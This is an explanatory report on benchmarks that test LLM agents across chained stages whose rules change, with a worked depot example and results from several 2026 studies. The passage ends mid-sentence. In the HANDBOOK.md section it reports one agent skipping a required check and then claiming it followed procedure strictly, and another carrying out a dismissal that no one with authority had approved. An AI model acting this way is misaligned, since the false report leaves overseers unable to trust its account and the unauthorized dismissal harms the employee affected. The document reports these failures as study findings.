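# Evaluating LLM agents on multi-stage tasks whose rules change between stages

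## What a task with changing rules is, and what it is meant to test

An LLM agent is a large language model that acts in an environment over many steps, calling a tool, reading the result and then calling another. Most tests of such agents set one problem under one set of rules. Some evaluations instead link several problems together and change the rules between them. An agent might spend the first part of a test buying supplies, then find that prices have changed, a tool has stopped working or the budget has shrunk. Its goal stays the same, and it keeps whatever it bought. Designers build tests this way to see whether an agent retains information that still matters, drops behaviour that no longer works, and prepares early for later stages.

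A *stage* is a part of the task in which the rules, constraints and resource allocation stay fixed. A *chain* is an ordered series of stages that one agent attempts from start to finish. A *rule change* is any difference between one stage and the next in what the agent may do, what earns reward, how the tools behave or what resources the agent receives. Including resources stretches the ordinary meaning of "rule" a little, but designers alter budgets and rules for the same reasons. A rule change is *announced* if the agent is told about it and *hidden* if the agent has to infer it from results.

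*Carried state* is whatever passes from one stage to the next: unspent resources, files, the condition of the environment, and the agent's own context or notes. The notes depend on the *harness*, the software around the model that builds its prompts, runs its tools and stores its records. A language model on its own keeps nothing between calls, but Ye (2026) points out in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* that a harness includes the system prompt and any earlier tool calls and results in every call. Two harnesses around the same model can therefore carry quite different information into the second stage, so a chain of stages always tests the model and the harness together.

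*Adaptation* means changing behaviour to suit the new rules while the goal stays the same. The goal must stay the same because an agent that pursues a new goal it has been given may only be following instructions. *Perseveration* means continuing a behaviour that the old rules rewarded and the new ones do not. An agent shows neither if it promptly abandons the old behaviour but fails to find one that suits the new rules. *Forward planning* means acting in an early stage to prepare for a later one, for instance by saving stock or writing down a fact that will be useful then.

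### Long tasks, batches of tasks, and chains

A long task is not a chain if its rules stay the same. *AgenticSTS* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies agent memory in one long, hard game. In a public benchmark of the game, frontier models across five configurations had no wins at the lowest difficulty, where the developer puts the human win rate at 16%. An agent surely needs memory and planning to get far in such a game. But as long as the rules don't change, a habit that works early keeps working, so the final result doesn't show whether the agent could have given it up. It is also hard to tell from the result which ability failed. Cheng and colleagues make a related complaint that when a harness appends the whole past to every prompt, the effect of any single memory component can't be separated from the rest.

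A batch of unrelated tasks has the reverse problem. The rules may differ a great deal from task to task, but the agent starts each task in a fresh context. An agent that handles fifty sets of rules this way has shown breadth but not adaptation, because it never had an old behaviour to change. It also can't plan for later tasks, because nothing it saves in one task is available in the next. According to *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026), most agent benchmarks still place the agent in a compact, closed world for one short task, and so require very little lasting memory.

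In a chain, the rules change between stages, but the effects of earlier stages carry over. A mistake in the first stage changes the problem the agent faces in the second, so the stages don't provide separate measurements the way unrelated tasks more or less do. Much of the difficulty in scoring chains comes from this dependence.

### Where the idea comes from

In 1942 Abraham Luchins studied whether people keep using a method after it stops being useful. He gave them a series of puzzles in which they had to measure out water with three jars. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units and a target of 100, the answer is to fill the second jar, then pour off the first jar's measure once and the third's twice. The same method solved every puzzle in the series. The next puzzle also had a much shorter solution, and the old method failed on the one after that. Most people kept using the old method where it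 still worked. Where it failed, *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, reports that many declared the puzzle insoluble, although a control group that saw only that puzzle solved it quickly. This is called the *Einstellung* (mental set) effect. A warning weakens it. Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022), a short popular account, reports that more than half of the subjects found the short solution after Luchins told them not to be blind. Luchins believed that practice beyond the first puzzle made no difference, but *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task* (Crooks and McNeil, 2009) found that it did in a test of 81 undergraduates. Of those with no practice, 76% used the short method on both of the first two puzzles that allowed it, compared with 22% after one practice puzzle and 7% after forty. On the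 puzzle that the old method could not solve, the success rate was 95% with no practice and 43% after forty puzzles, though it did not fall steadily (everyone in the ten-puzzle group solved it). Only that last puzzle tests for perseveration as defined above, because on the others the old method still gives a correct answer and only takes more effort.

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which Grant and Berg devised in 1948, the rule changes while the task looks the same. Nyhus and Barceló (2009) describe the standard form in *The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test and the cognitive assessment*. A person matches up to 128 cards to four key cards by colour, shape or number, and uses the examiner's feedback to work out which of these is the rule. After ten correct matches in a row, the examiner switches the rule without warning. Continuing to sort by the old rule is the classic perseverative error,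 but in clinical scoring the principle used to judge perseveration depends partly on the person's own responses. Howlett and Moseley (2024), in *An improved diagrammatic procedure*, list equating this principle with the previous rule among the common misunderstandings. In reversal learning, which is simpler, a rat, a monkey or a person learns which of two options brings a reward, and once the choice is reliable the experimenter swaps them. Researchers long took the result as a measure of how well the subject can hold back a response. Izquierdo, Brigman and colleagues (2017), in *The neural basis of reversal learning*, argue that it also depends on other processes, including learning from rewards and their absence, and estimating how likely a reversal is (a subject that has been through several has some reason to expect another).

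Agent tests have borrowed these designs fairly directly. Ye, for example, adapts card sorting by changing which tools are reliable without telling the agent. One lesson from the older work is that agent tests need a *matched control*, a run that is identical except for the one factor under test, such as the rule change. Bilalić and colleagues gave chess experts a position with a familiar winning sequence and a shorter, less familiar one, and then the same position with the familiar sequence blocked. Every player found the short solution in the blocked position, but those who had seen the earlier version took 78 seconds, while a comparable group who had not took 37. A tester who counted only solved positions, or who had no second group, would have missed the effect.

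The other lesson is that the same score can have different causes. After Brenda Milner's work with epilepsy patients in 1963, clinicians came to treat perseverative errors in card sorting as a sign of damage to the frontal lobes. Nyhus and Barceló review decades of later studies in which damage elsewhere in the brain produced the same errors. Agents' errors seem likely to have several causes too. An agent may keep to the old behaviour because it lost the notice of the change, because it has the notice in its context but fails to act on it, or because it never detected that its results had turned bad, and the error count is the same in each case.

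### The formal picture

Each stage *k* is a decision problem with four parts of its own:

- a transition rule Pₖ, which fixes how the environment moves from one state to the next when the agent acts;
- a reward rule Rₖ;
- a set of constraints Cₖ on what the agent may do;
- an allocation bₖ, the resources that arrive at the start of the stage.

If stage *k* ends in state eₖ, stage *k*+1 begins in state eₖ + bₖ₊₁, where + adds the new resources to whatever is left. The rules change between the two stages whenever at least one of the four parts differs.

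Suppose the score of a chain is the sum of the rewards from all its stages. The best total still available to an agent that starts stage *k* in state *s* is then

Vₖ(s) = max [ rₖ + Vₖ₊₁(eₖ + bₖ₊₁) ],

where rₖ is the reward that the agent collects during stage *k*, the maximum runs over everything that Cₖ permits, and the value after the last stage is zero. (Where chance plays a part, expected values take the place of certain ones.) Forward planning lives in the second term. An agent that looks only at the first will do as well as possible in each stage taken by itself and may still end up with a poor total.

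Mathematically, a chain of stages can be treated as a single large decision problem by adding the stage number to the state. Keeping the stages separate is useful in practice because the tester knows where the boundaries are and can compare what the agent did just before one with what it did just after. When the change is hidden, the agent doesn't know where the boundaries are and has to infer the current stage along with other facts about the world.

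In *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) describes an agent that, at each step, chooses what to do based on the current input, its current goals and what it retrieves from memory, then updates its memory with what just happened. Du treats the memory as a belief state, the term in decision theory for an internal summary of the past that stands in for the parts of the world an agent cannot observe. In a chain, this memory carries over from one stage to the next while P, R, C and b change. The carried state therefore has two parts, eₖ in the environment and the agent's memory in the harness, which are not guaranteed to agree.

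### A worked example: the depot

In an invented example, a depot can ship up to 4 units per stage in total, by a North route or a South route. Unshipped units carry over to the next stage. The agent's goal throughout is to earn as many points as it can over three stages.

| Stage | Units arriving | Points per unit, North | Points per unit, South | Notice shown in this stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
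| 1 | 6 | 3 | 1 | Which route will pay 5 in stage 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | The two prices have swapped |
| 3 | 0 | 5 or 4 | 4 or 5 | None |

The agent has the allocations for all three stages from the start, and it knows that in stage 3 one route will yield 5 and the other 4. Only the stage 1 notice shows which route will yield 5.

The best possible total is 38 points. Ten units arrive in all. Stage 3 has room for four of them at 5 points each, which makes 20, and the other six can earn at most 3 points each in the earlier stages, which makes 18. To reach 38, the agent can ship 4 units by North in stage 1 for 12 points and keep 2. Four more arrive, so it has 6. In stage 2 it ships 2 by South for 6 points and keeps 4. In stage 3 it ships those 4 by the better route for 20 points.

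Shipping 3, 3 and 4 units also reaches 38, as does shipping 2, 4 and 4. But 4, 2 and 4 is the natural plan to use as the reference, because an agent in stage 1 does not yet know how many points stage 2 will offer and so has a reason to take the 3 points while they are available. The ties limit what a tester can conclude from stage 1. Shipping three units there is not a mistake, but shipping one is, because the depot then holds more than the later stages have room to ship.

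Stage 2 tests adaptation, because the agent has to switch from shipping by North to shipping by South. The change is announced, so the stage tests whether the agent acts on a notice it has been given. Without the notice, the agent would have to infer the swap from its earnings. An agent that keeps shipping by North is perseverating, and it earns 1 point per unit.

The same stage also tests whether the agent plans ahead. The agent has six units and can ship up to four at a good price. Shipping four earns 12 points now and leaves two units for stage 3, worth at most 10, for a total of 22 from this stage to the end. Shipping two earns only 6 now but leaves four units worth 20, for a total of 26. A tester can therefore judge adaptation by where the agent sent the units and planning by how many it sent, even though both come from a single decision.

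Stage 3 tests the agent's memory. The agent read the notice in stage 1, had no use for it in stage 2, and needs it now. Du warns that a harness which repeatedly summarizes old context tends to lose details like this, which came up only once, even if they turn out to be important.

Even this simple task cannot measure the three abilities entirely separately. An agent should hold units back in stage 2 whether or not it still has the notice, because even the worse route in stage 3 earns 4 points per unit, compared with 3 in stage 2. Forgetting the notice therefore does not explain a failure to plan. But a failure to plan does affect the measurement of memory. Each unit sent by the wrong route in stage 3 loses one point, so an agent that arrives with two units instead of four has half as much to lose by forgetting. An agent that no longer has the notice will also pick the better route half the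 time if it guesses. If the better route is always South, an agent that simply carries on from stage 2 will appear to have remembered, so the designer has to vary the better route from run to run.

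## How rules and resources are made to change between stages

In stage 2 of the depot task, the designer changed the prices but not the routes, told the agent about the change, and had the new prices fully replace the old ones. A different choice on any of these three points would have changed what the stage tests.

### What changes

| What changes | Part of the stage | A version for the depot | What the agent has to do |
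|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Cₖ | The North route closes | Find a plan that does without an action |
| Payoffs | Rₖ | The two prices swap | Choose differently among actions that all still work |
| Interfaces | Pₖ | The shipping command gets a new name | Write the same action in a new form |
| Tools | Pₖ | The stock counter starts giving wrong figures | Check the tool or find a substitute |
| Budgets | bₖ | Two units arrive in place of four | Manage with less, or have saved |

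Permission changes are fairly easy to score because a forbidden action usually leaves a trace. In *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026), a builder agent reads a simulated company's documents, writes a customer-support agent from them, and keeps it up to date through six stages of policy. At one point the company pauses emergency credits. A support agent that keeps granting them is perseverating, and the credits appear in the company's records.

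When only the payoffs change, every action still works and no call returns an error, so an agent that gets no notice can detect the change only from its falling scores. In *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), agents handle a series of cases, in settings such as finance and healthcare, by choosing among four actions of increasing strength. A hidden rule determines which details of a case matter and in which direction. Partway through, the environment swaps one of those details for a different one and reverses the effect of another. On a scale where random choice earns 0 and perfect choice 100, the best of eight models, Gemini-3.8-Flash, scored 67.25. In a control without the change, scores were higher by 6.2 points on average and by 14.7 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but by less than one point for the weakest models. Those models had hardly learned the first rule, so they lost little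 when it changed. A small drop after a rule change is therefore a good sign only if the agent was doing well before it.

An interface can change while the tools behind it work as before. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) defines three such changes: adding outdated examples to a tool's description, renaming its parameters, and adding distractor tools whose descriptions overlap with the right one. The agent's old plan is still correct, and only the wording of the call has to change. Failure therefore suggests a problem with how the agent reads tool definitions and is weak evidence about whether it can revise a plan.

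Tools can also become less reliable, as in Ye's adaptation of card sorting. In one environment that Devanathan and colleagues built, from the fourth stage on, some writes to the ticketing system fail temporarily, the support agent's process restarts mid-conversation, and each prompt has a length limit. These changes are separate from company policy, so a ticket can now fail even when the agent has every rule right.

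Changes in resources differ from other changes because agents often need to prepare for them in advance. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) simulates company finances over 132 months. External conditions turn from favourable to adverse, and most failures occur between months 40 and 60, when it is late to start saving.

A real change can span more than one row of the table. In *Agent Skills Under Change*, Yuan, Jia and colleagues (2026) study how agents maintain "Skills", written procedures that an agent stores and reuses. In their example, a payment service renames an argument and also changes the unit in which it expects the amount. The agent has to correct the call, the conversion and any stored examples that use the old convention, while leaving unrelated payment rules alone. Designers should alter one thing at a time to learn which kind of change an agent finds hard, but a realistic test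 should probably combine changes.

### Whether the agent is told

Evaluators can separate the difficulty of noticing a change from the difficulty of responding to it by running the same change once announced and once hidden. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found that telling agents about a change restored a substantial part of the performance they had lost to it.

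There is a middle case, common in offices, in which the new rule is written down but nobody points it out. The builder agent of Devanathan and colleagues gets no list of changes. New documents and chat messages arrive, some pages change, others move to an archive, and superseded drafts stay searchable. Keeping such a change unmarked takes some work, because coding agents look at file dates. The setup scripts in the larger of the two evolving environments therefore reset the modification times of all files, and the instructions forbid the builder to compare the documents with saved copies from an earlier stage. Even so, finding the rule was not the main obstacle. In every environment, more failures came from support agents that already held the necessary rules than from rules the builder had missed. (That count covers all tickets, including those whose rules had not changed.)

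Designers must also choose what triggers a hidden change. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), an agent learns which objects produce an effect, and the rule switches without notice after a set number of successes. Card sorting works the same way. This ensures that an agent has succeeded under the old rule before the switch, but agents reach the switch at different times, and those that never master the first rule are not tested on the second. *LongBusBench* (2026), a test of agents that control bus routes, instead changes conditions after the first hour, whatever the agent has done. The change then comes at the same time for every agent, but some may not have formed a habit that they need to give up.

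A designer can also let the agent discover a rule by breaking it. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) do this in *AdaPlanBench*, a set of 307 household tasks. They had several models propose plans for each task, identified the tools the plans relied on, and wrote constraints that rule those tools out. If the task is to get wrinkles out of a suit and the plans use an iron, a *world constraint* might be that there is no iron at home, and a *user constraint* might be that the user worries about anything that produces high heat. They then had the models plan again under these constraints and used the new plans to write more constraints. At the middle of three difficulty levels, a task has about 20 world constraints and 22 user constraints on average.

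The agent starts with only the task. It proposes a plan, LLM judges compare the plan with a hidden list of constraints, and a simulated user tells the agent which ones it broke. The run ends when a plan breaks no constraints, when the turns run out, or when the agent goes two turns in a row without breaking a new constraint. The last condition stops runs in which the agent keeps breaking constraints it already knows about. To count as a success, the final plan must break no constraints and the judges must rate it at least 4 out of 5 on feasibility, physical plausibility, effectiveness and safety.

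At the middle level, GPT-5 succeeded on 67.75% of tasks and GPT-5-Mini on 61.89%, while most of the other eight models tested stayed below 45%. Gemini-3.1-Pro ended 91% of its runs with a plan that broke no constraint, but many of those plans weren't good enough for the task, and it succeeded on only 34.53%. Across all ten models, agents broke an already disclosed constraint about 0.8 times per task, and 17.91% of runs ended because of these repeated violations.

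To test whether forgetting explained the models' difficulty, Liu and colleagues restated every disclosed constraint at every turn. The share of runs that ended in a plan breaking no constraints typically rose by 5 to 15 points, but accuracy rose by less than 3 points for three of the four models. Keeping track of constraints was therefore part of the difficulty, but making a good plan under so many of them was harder.

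The constraints here hold from the first turn and only the agent's knowledge of them changes, so this is not a chain in the sense used in this report. A method that fails on turn 5 would have failed on turn 1 too, so repeating it isn't quite perseveration. It would be easy to use the same device in a chain, though. The tester could introduce a new rule silently at the start of a stage, reveal it when the agent first breaks it, and count how many violations the agent needs before it stops. One drawback would remain, because what an agent learns depends on what it proposes. An agent that never thinks of using an iron is never told that there isn't one, so two agents on the same turn of the same task may have quite different information.

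### What becomes of the old rule

Outright replacement is the simplest case, but testing it alone would not catch an agent that discarded everything at each stage boundary, because that agent would never apply an outdated rule. Devanathan and colleagues therefore divide the tickets in each later stage into three groups, according to whether their rules have changed, stayed the same, or just been introduced. The policy changes are of four kinds: a new value or owner for an existing rule, a rule for a new situation, a withdrawn clause, and a renamed label.

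Yuan and colleagues build the same idea into their definition of success. They pair each change with *affected* tasks, which require new behaviour, and *protected* tasks, which don't. Each of four indicators is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise: every affected task recovers (R), every protected task still works (K), the agent respects the applicable behavioural rules (B), and it delivers the required output (X). The update succeeds only if the product R × K × B × X equals 1. This is strict, but a sum would let an agent offset a broken old capability by doing well on the new one.

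A change may also be temporary. A company might waive a fee for a single request and then apply the ordinary rule again. The error to look for is then the opposite of perseveration, in which the agent adapts to the change but doesn't return to the ordinary rule when it ends.

Bringing back an old rule after a longer absence tests whether the agent kept it or has to learn it again. A designer can vary the length of the absence, much as *EvoLink-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) varies the interval between related tasks. In *LongBusBench*, the bus conditions run in the order A, B, A, for one hour, four hours and three hours. The final phase is easy to misread on its own, because an agent that never adapted to B and ran its A programme all day will perform very well when A returns. Only its record under B distinguishes it from an agent that adapted twice.

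Restoring an earlier version also helps only if that version is correct. Yuan and colleagues distinguish *reversion*, in which an earlier rule returns, from *rollback*, in which the agent undoes a bad update of its own. They ran four streams of 16 successive updates, and a model rewrote the whole stored Skill at each update. The model made one error that persisted from step 8 to step 15 and was saved in a checkpoint, so the rollback restored a faulty version. That error accounts for all eight failures among the 64 resulting states.

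In the remaining case, the old rule stays valid somewhere else. A company may tighten permissions in the new release of its software while customers on the older release keep the old ones. The agent then has to store both versions of the rule, along with the conditions under which each applies. Many memory systems make this difficult because they overwrite a single record with the latest value. *EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this failure *state collapse*, in which the agent loses both the earlier behaviour and the context that explained when it was right.

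### Building a chain of versions

Xu and colleagues built chains in three domains: command-line work, software development and personal preferences. The command-line chains start from the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, an existing test of agents that work by typing commands.

1. **Analyse the workflow.** The designers separate the objective of a task from everything around it, such as files, commands, software dependencies, input and output formats, and tests. The objective has to stay the same and the rest may change.
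2. **Plan the updates.** An agent-assisted process proposes plausible changes. The designers keep those that preserve the objective and order them from simpler to more complex.
3. **Let each version inherit the last.** Version 3 starts from the environment of version 2, so a folder that moved stays moved unless a later update moves it again.
4. **Run a reference solution.** Each version has its own tests and a known solution that must pass them. The designers repair or discard versions that fail.

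In one chain, the goal is always to push a web page called hello.html and serve it on port 8080. The deployment mechanism, folder, permissions and policy on code branches change between versions.

The process produced 356 changed versions, of which quality control removed 4. The remaining 352 and the 89 initial tasks make 441 instances, in 85 chains of five versions and 4 chains of four. Nearly half of the changes (49.1%) concern input, output or protocols, such as where a file has to go. Only 4.6% concern meaning, policy or evaluation rules. The test therefore mostly covers operational details, which probably make up most software updates too.

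An agent can carry only its memory from one of these stages to the next. Each stage is a complete task with its own instruction and a prepared workspace, so the agent never inherits its own files. In the software domain, the agent works through a project's real history of code changes, and after each step the test replaces the agent's attempt with the correct change. This prevents early mistakes from distorting the measurements of later stages. Terminus 2, the command-line agent in these experiments, has no persistent memory module. Unless memory is added, it starts each of the five related tasks as if it were the first, with no earlier behaviour to repeat.

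Xu and colleagues then tested a remedy for state collapse, a memory method called EvoMem. Whenever an agent revises or overwrites part of its memory, EvoMem saves a "patch" with the old content, the new content, the reason for the change, the evidence for it, and when it happened. Pure additions need no patch. To answer a later question, the agent retrieves its latest memory as usual, along with any patches that seem relevant. The results below are percentages averaged over eight models.

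| Domain | Step accuracy | Step accuracy with EvoMem | Chain accuracy | Chain accuracy with EvoMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command line | 43.6 | 46.0 | 21.5 | 27.6 |
| Software | 27.9 | 28.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Preferences | 47.3 | 49.0 | 40.0 | 43.2 |

Step accuracy averages 39.6% over the three domains, and EvoMem adds 1.5 points. The chain figures can't be compared across domains. A command-line or preference chain counts as correct only if the agent gets every step right, whereas the software figure is the share of steps solved consecutively from the start. Preference chains are also very short (505 questions across 313 chains), so their chain accuracy stays close to their step accuracy.

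These averages combine the initial tasks with the changed versions, so they don't show how much performance falls after the rules change. Comparing early with late versions wouldn't isolate the effect of the changes either, because the designers put the more complex updates later.

EvoMem's largest gains are in command-line chains, where GPT-5.5's completion rate rose from 31.8% to 45.5%. But Terminus 2 has no memory of its own, so EvoMem adds both a memory and a history of changes, and some of the gain may come from remembering earlier attempts. The gains in software are small and uneven, and step accuracy fell for Gemini-3.1-Pro and Kimi-K2.6. More encouragingly, the share of cases in which an agent's change broke behaviour that had worked before fell from 9.09% to 6.32% across three models.

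Xu and colleagues also checked whether agents used the patches. EvoMem's gain was 8.3 points on tasks where terms from a patch appeared in the agent's later reasoning or commands, and 2.6 points on the others. This suggests that patches may help when agents act on them, but the comparison is not controlled because the first group of tasks was much easier. Without EvoMem, agents succeeded 80.6% of the time on that group and 46.8% on the other.

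The preference results cast doubt on how much state collapse explains, at least in that domain. For questions about where a user's changing preference is heading, the ordinary memory system had stored all the necessary evidence 92.2% of the time, but accuracy was 46.6%, so most of the errors must have happened with the evidence available. EvoMem raised the two figures to 96.6% and 51.7%. With GPT-5.5 as the model, however, accuracy on these questions fell by 4.3 points, possibly because old versions of a preference made it harder to pick out the current one.

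### What a changed stage has to pass

A stage can run without errors and still be useless as a test because nobody can solve it, or because only someone who already knows the answer can. A reference solution rules out only the first problem. To check for both, Devanathan and colleagues required a scripted agent that followed the true rules to resolve every ticket through the live system, and human reviewers who had not seen the answers to confirm that the documents and records led to a single outcome. Some new rules make the original goal impossible, and an agent that then declines is behaving correctly. Yuan and colleagues record this as a separate outcome rather than as adaptation, because the agent found no new way to reach the goal.

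The old strategy must also fail after the change, because a task it still solves would not test adaptation. Singh and colleagues keep a changed task only if an adapted solution passes and the original solution fails. Yuan and colleagues also run obsolete solutions to make sure the scoring rejects them. In the software chains of Xu and colleagues, every step has at least one test that fails before the correct change and passes after it. For their command-line chains, they describe running each version's own reference solution on it, but not the previous version's.

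Sometimes the old strategy still works after a rule change, but less well. In *LongBusBench*, even badly tuned programmes for spacing out buses did better than no control across seven kinds of disturbance. Such a stage needs a graded score because a pass/fail score would not show the decline, much as counting solved puzzles would not have shown it in Luchins's experiment.

An agent can also avoid adapting by guessing. Devanathan and colleagues write many of their tickets in pairs that share an opening message but have different private details and different correct outcomes, so any default answer fails at least one ticket in each pair.

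A subtler flaw is that the best plan may not need the ability under test. Suppose the depot could ship 6 units in stage 1 instead of 4. An agent could then send all 6 by North for 18 points, ship nothing in stage 2, and send the 4 new units by the better route in stage 3 for 20. That makes 38, the best possible total. The notice still appears in stage 2, and shipping by North out of habit would still score poorly there, but the agent can get the top score without using the new stage 2 prices.

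To check for this, a designer can calculate the best total for an agent without the ability and subtract it from the best total overall. The difference is the most the ability can be worth in that task.

| Agent | Best total, stage 1 limit of 4 | Best total, stage 1 limit of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Has all three abilities | 38 | 38 |
| Never ships by South in stage 2 | 34 | 38 |
| Earns as much as it can in each stage, ignoring later ones | 34 | 30 |
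| Has lost the notice and guesses the route in stage 3 | 36 on average | 36 on average |

With the limit at 4, only 8 of the 10 units fit into stages 1 and 3, so an agent must send out at least 2 in stage 2 to reach 38, and adaptation is worth 4 points. Raising the limit reduces that to zero, so the task tests only planning. It also doubles the value of planning, from 4 points to 8, because a short-sighted agent can now empty the depot in stage 1. The first column also shows that an agent that can't adapt and one that can't plan both score 34, so the total doesn't reveal which ability is missing.

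Finally, the agent must not be able to recall the answer from its training data. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by altering the rules. Experts wrote ten company handbooks, and each of the 65 office tasks comes with its own altered version, 20 to 124 pages long. The alterations change details that determine the correct outcome, such as who may approve a dismissal or whether a laboratory result stays valid for six months or twelve. An agent that relies on a remembered version makes mistakes wherever it differs from the altered one. Programs check the final state of the files, mailboxes and calendars against 824 criteria, of which 592 cover what the agent must do and 232 cover what it must not do. A trial passes only if it meets all the criteria for its task.

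By July 2026, Panavas and colleagues had tested 30 model configurations. The best, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting, passed 36.2% of trials, and most frontier configurations passed fewer than 25%. Many failures were narrow; allowing one missed criterion per trial raised the pass rate of Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting from 21.9% to about 46%.

The reported failures have little to do with remembered policies. In one task, a laboratory result was a day too old and the handbook required the agent to stop. Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted the request to the insurer without opening the result, then reported that it had followed the procedure strictly. In another, a vice-president without the necessary authority ordered a dismissal. GPT-5.5 carried it out, in one trial after searching for the required authorisation and finding none. In these cases the rule was in a document available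 to the agent, but the agent skipped the check or ignored the result. Altering the handbooks prevents agents from relying on remembered policies, but this doesn't show that the alterations cause the low scores. The scores also don't measure adaptation, because the tasks are separate rather than chained. A chain could use the same handbooks in sequence, with one altered version in force in each stage.

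This protection also weakens once the tasks are public, and Panavas and colleagues have released all of theirs. Knowing a base handbook doesn't reveal an unseen variant, but a model trained on the released variants may have memorized them. Wang and colleagues partly avoid this problem by generating their episodes automatically, so a tester can produce new ones when the old ones become familiar.

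## What one stage hands on to the next

After deciding how the rules change, a designer must decide what carries over from one stage to the next. This can include the *environment*, the agent's *context and notes*, and the *consequences of earlier decisions*, meaning the limits and obligations those decisions leave behind. For example, if the depot agent could promise a customer a delivery in stage 3, refilling the depot would not cancel the promise.

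These categories overlap because a consequence usually leaves some trace in the environment or the context. Treating consequences separately still helps, since a tester can restore the files without removing an obligation. Consequences are also easy to overlook in a long log. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes in which only two changed anything outside the agent, one by renaming an account and the other by sending a message to the wrong person.

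In each case, the tester can keep everything, reset to the same reference state for every agent, or keep some things and reset the rest.

| What carries over | Kept in full | Reset to a reference state | A mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | The agent works with its own files and stock, so its errors can spread | Everyone gets the same files and stock, so preparing them earns nothing | The agent keeps its own files if they pass a check |
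| Context and notes | The agent can reuse what it learned, including what it got wrong | Each stage starts with an empty conversation, so old habits go along with old facts | Only a summary or a chosen file crosses over |
| Consequences | Early choices limit later ones | Later stages ignore early choices | Some choices bind the agent and the tester fixes the rest |

In the depot example, a reset can reverse which agent scores higher. Suppose the tester sets the stock to 4 units at the start of stage 3, whatever the agent has left. The short-sighted agent ships 4 units in each of the first two stages for 24 points, then ships the new load by the better route for 20 more. Its total is 44, while the agent that held units back still gets 38. Because the reset penalizes good planning, a tester who uses one should not treat the sum of the stage scores as a measure of planning. But the same reset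 improves the measurement of memory, because every agent now has the same 4 points to lose by forgetting the notice.

### Files, stock and tools

Software projects are the usual setting for full carryover. Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, built 69 tasks of 5 to 15 dependent steps. Each step is a request that represents several hours of engineering, and the agent starts it from the code it has already written. The strongest of nine frontier models solved 18.5% of the tasks, and 38 tasks were not solved by any model. This design lets early decisions affect later steps, as they do in real projects. It also makes failures hard to trace, because a fault that appears in step 10 may have been introduced in step 2.

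*StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) carries the agent's code over to the next stage but tests it first. The agent builds a small web server that stores records, such as users and orders, and then receives up to 100 requests to change it. Each request combines five changes, such as adding a type of record, deleting one or renaming a field. These are announced rule changes, since a server that keeps using a deleted or renamed field no longer passes. The test software keeps a correct description of the server, updates it with every request and generates new tests from it without an LLM. The agent never sees the tests, and the run ends if its server fails them. In a second version, the agent gets feedback on the failure and two more attempts before the run ends.

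Every stage starts from code that the agent wrote and that passed the previous tests. A clumsy design can still cause trouble later, but an error that the tests detect can't carry over to the next stage. This also means that no run tests how an agent copes with a mistake it failed to repair.

Sobal and colleagues ran seven open-weight models in six harnesses, with 20 scenarios for each combination. Without feedback, the best combination (GLM-5 in the Mini-SWE harness) passed 6.2 turns on average, counting the initial build, and most combinations passed fewer than two. The servers were still small when the agents failed, so neither a large codebase nor a very long history can be the main reason for the failures. Feedback and retries raised the number of turns passed by up to 12 times. For the stronger models, the gap between the best and worst harness was up to sixfold.

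Those results date from June 2026 and cover no closed models, and this kind of ability is improving quickly. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) had agents build 17 web products through 241 successive feature requests and judged only the finished products. Over three releases of one model family, the rate of fully working builds on the public products rose from 3% to 53%. Judging only the finished product, as a customer would, gives the agent time to find and fix its own errors, but it doesn't show when a remaining fault arose.

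A reset makes more sense when the question is whether an agent has learned something. In the game Minecraft, an agent that enters a stage with a wooden pickaxe can mine stone at once, while an agent without one first has to find a tree, collect wood and make the pickaxe. The equipped agent gets further, but its score doesn't show whether it learned anything in the earlier stage.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MC-EvoBench*, therefore take the pickaxe away. Their catalogue has 80 tasks and 19 chains, 12 of them for the main evaluation, and a program verifies each stage. To test for learning, they let an agent practise on source tasks and then freeze whatever it is allowed to retain, such as memories, prompts or updates to the model. They reset the world and empty the inventory, and only this declared material crosses into the target tasks. They compare four conditions under the same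 budget of game steps, with five random seeds each:

- no earlier practice;
- practice on related tasks;
- practice on unrelated tasks, to see whether any practice would have helped as much;
- practice on the related tasks in shuffled order, to see whether the order matters.

Related practice did not improve results on either of the two tests that involve making tools. It slightly improved results on a third test, which involves crafting with a different species of wood, but that gain depended on one seed. All the confidence intervals included zero.

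This is weak evidence that experience doesn't help, because the agents played the game so poorly. On the 12 main chains, the best method passed 8.4% of the planned stages, and an agent that did nothing passed 1.5%. Adding an LLM planner lowered the pass rate. One agent, JARVIS-1, passed 7.5% of stages without a planner and between 1.5% and 2.8% with one. Many runs stopped while the agent was still trying to collect wood or craft something, so they never reached the stages where a retained skill might have shown.

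Emptying the inventory between stages isn't always right either, because it can waste an agent's forward planning. For example, an agent may make a pickaxe in one stage because a later stage will need stone, and a reset would take the pickaxe away.

### The conversation and the notes

In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when an agent's session never resets. They ran tasks from two existing tests, first each in a fresh session and then one after another in a single session, with the same grading.

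The tests differ in what else carries over. In GAIA2, the agent is a personal assistant on a simulated phone with email, messages, a calendar and contacts. The conversation, memory, files and phone state persist through sequences of 4 to 20 tasks. Froger and colleagues ordered the tasks so that a correct solution never spoils a later task, and dropped 65 tasks that did not fit such an order. Any errors the agent makes persist into later tasks. In SWE-Bench Pro, the agent fixes up to 40 reported issues in one software project. The conversation and the agent's home folder persist, but before each task the project's code is replaced with the correct starting version, and the agent is told about the replacement.

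The table gives the change in success rate from fresh sessions to the single session, in percentage points.

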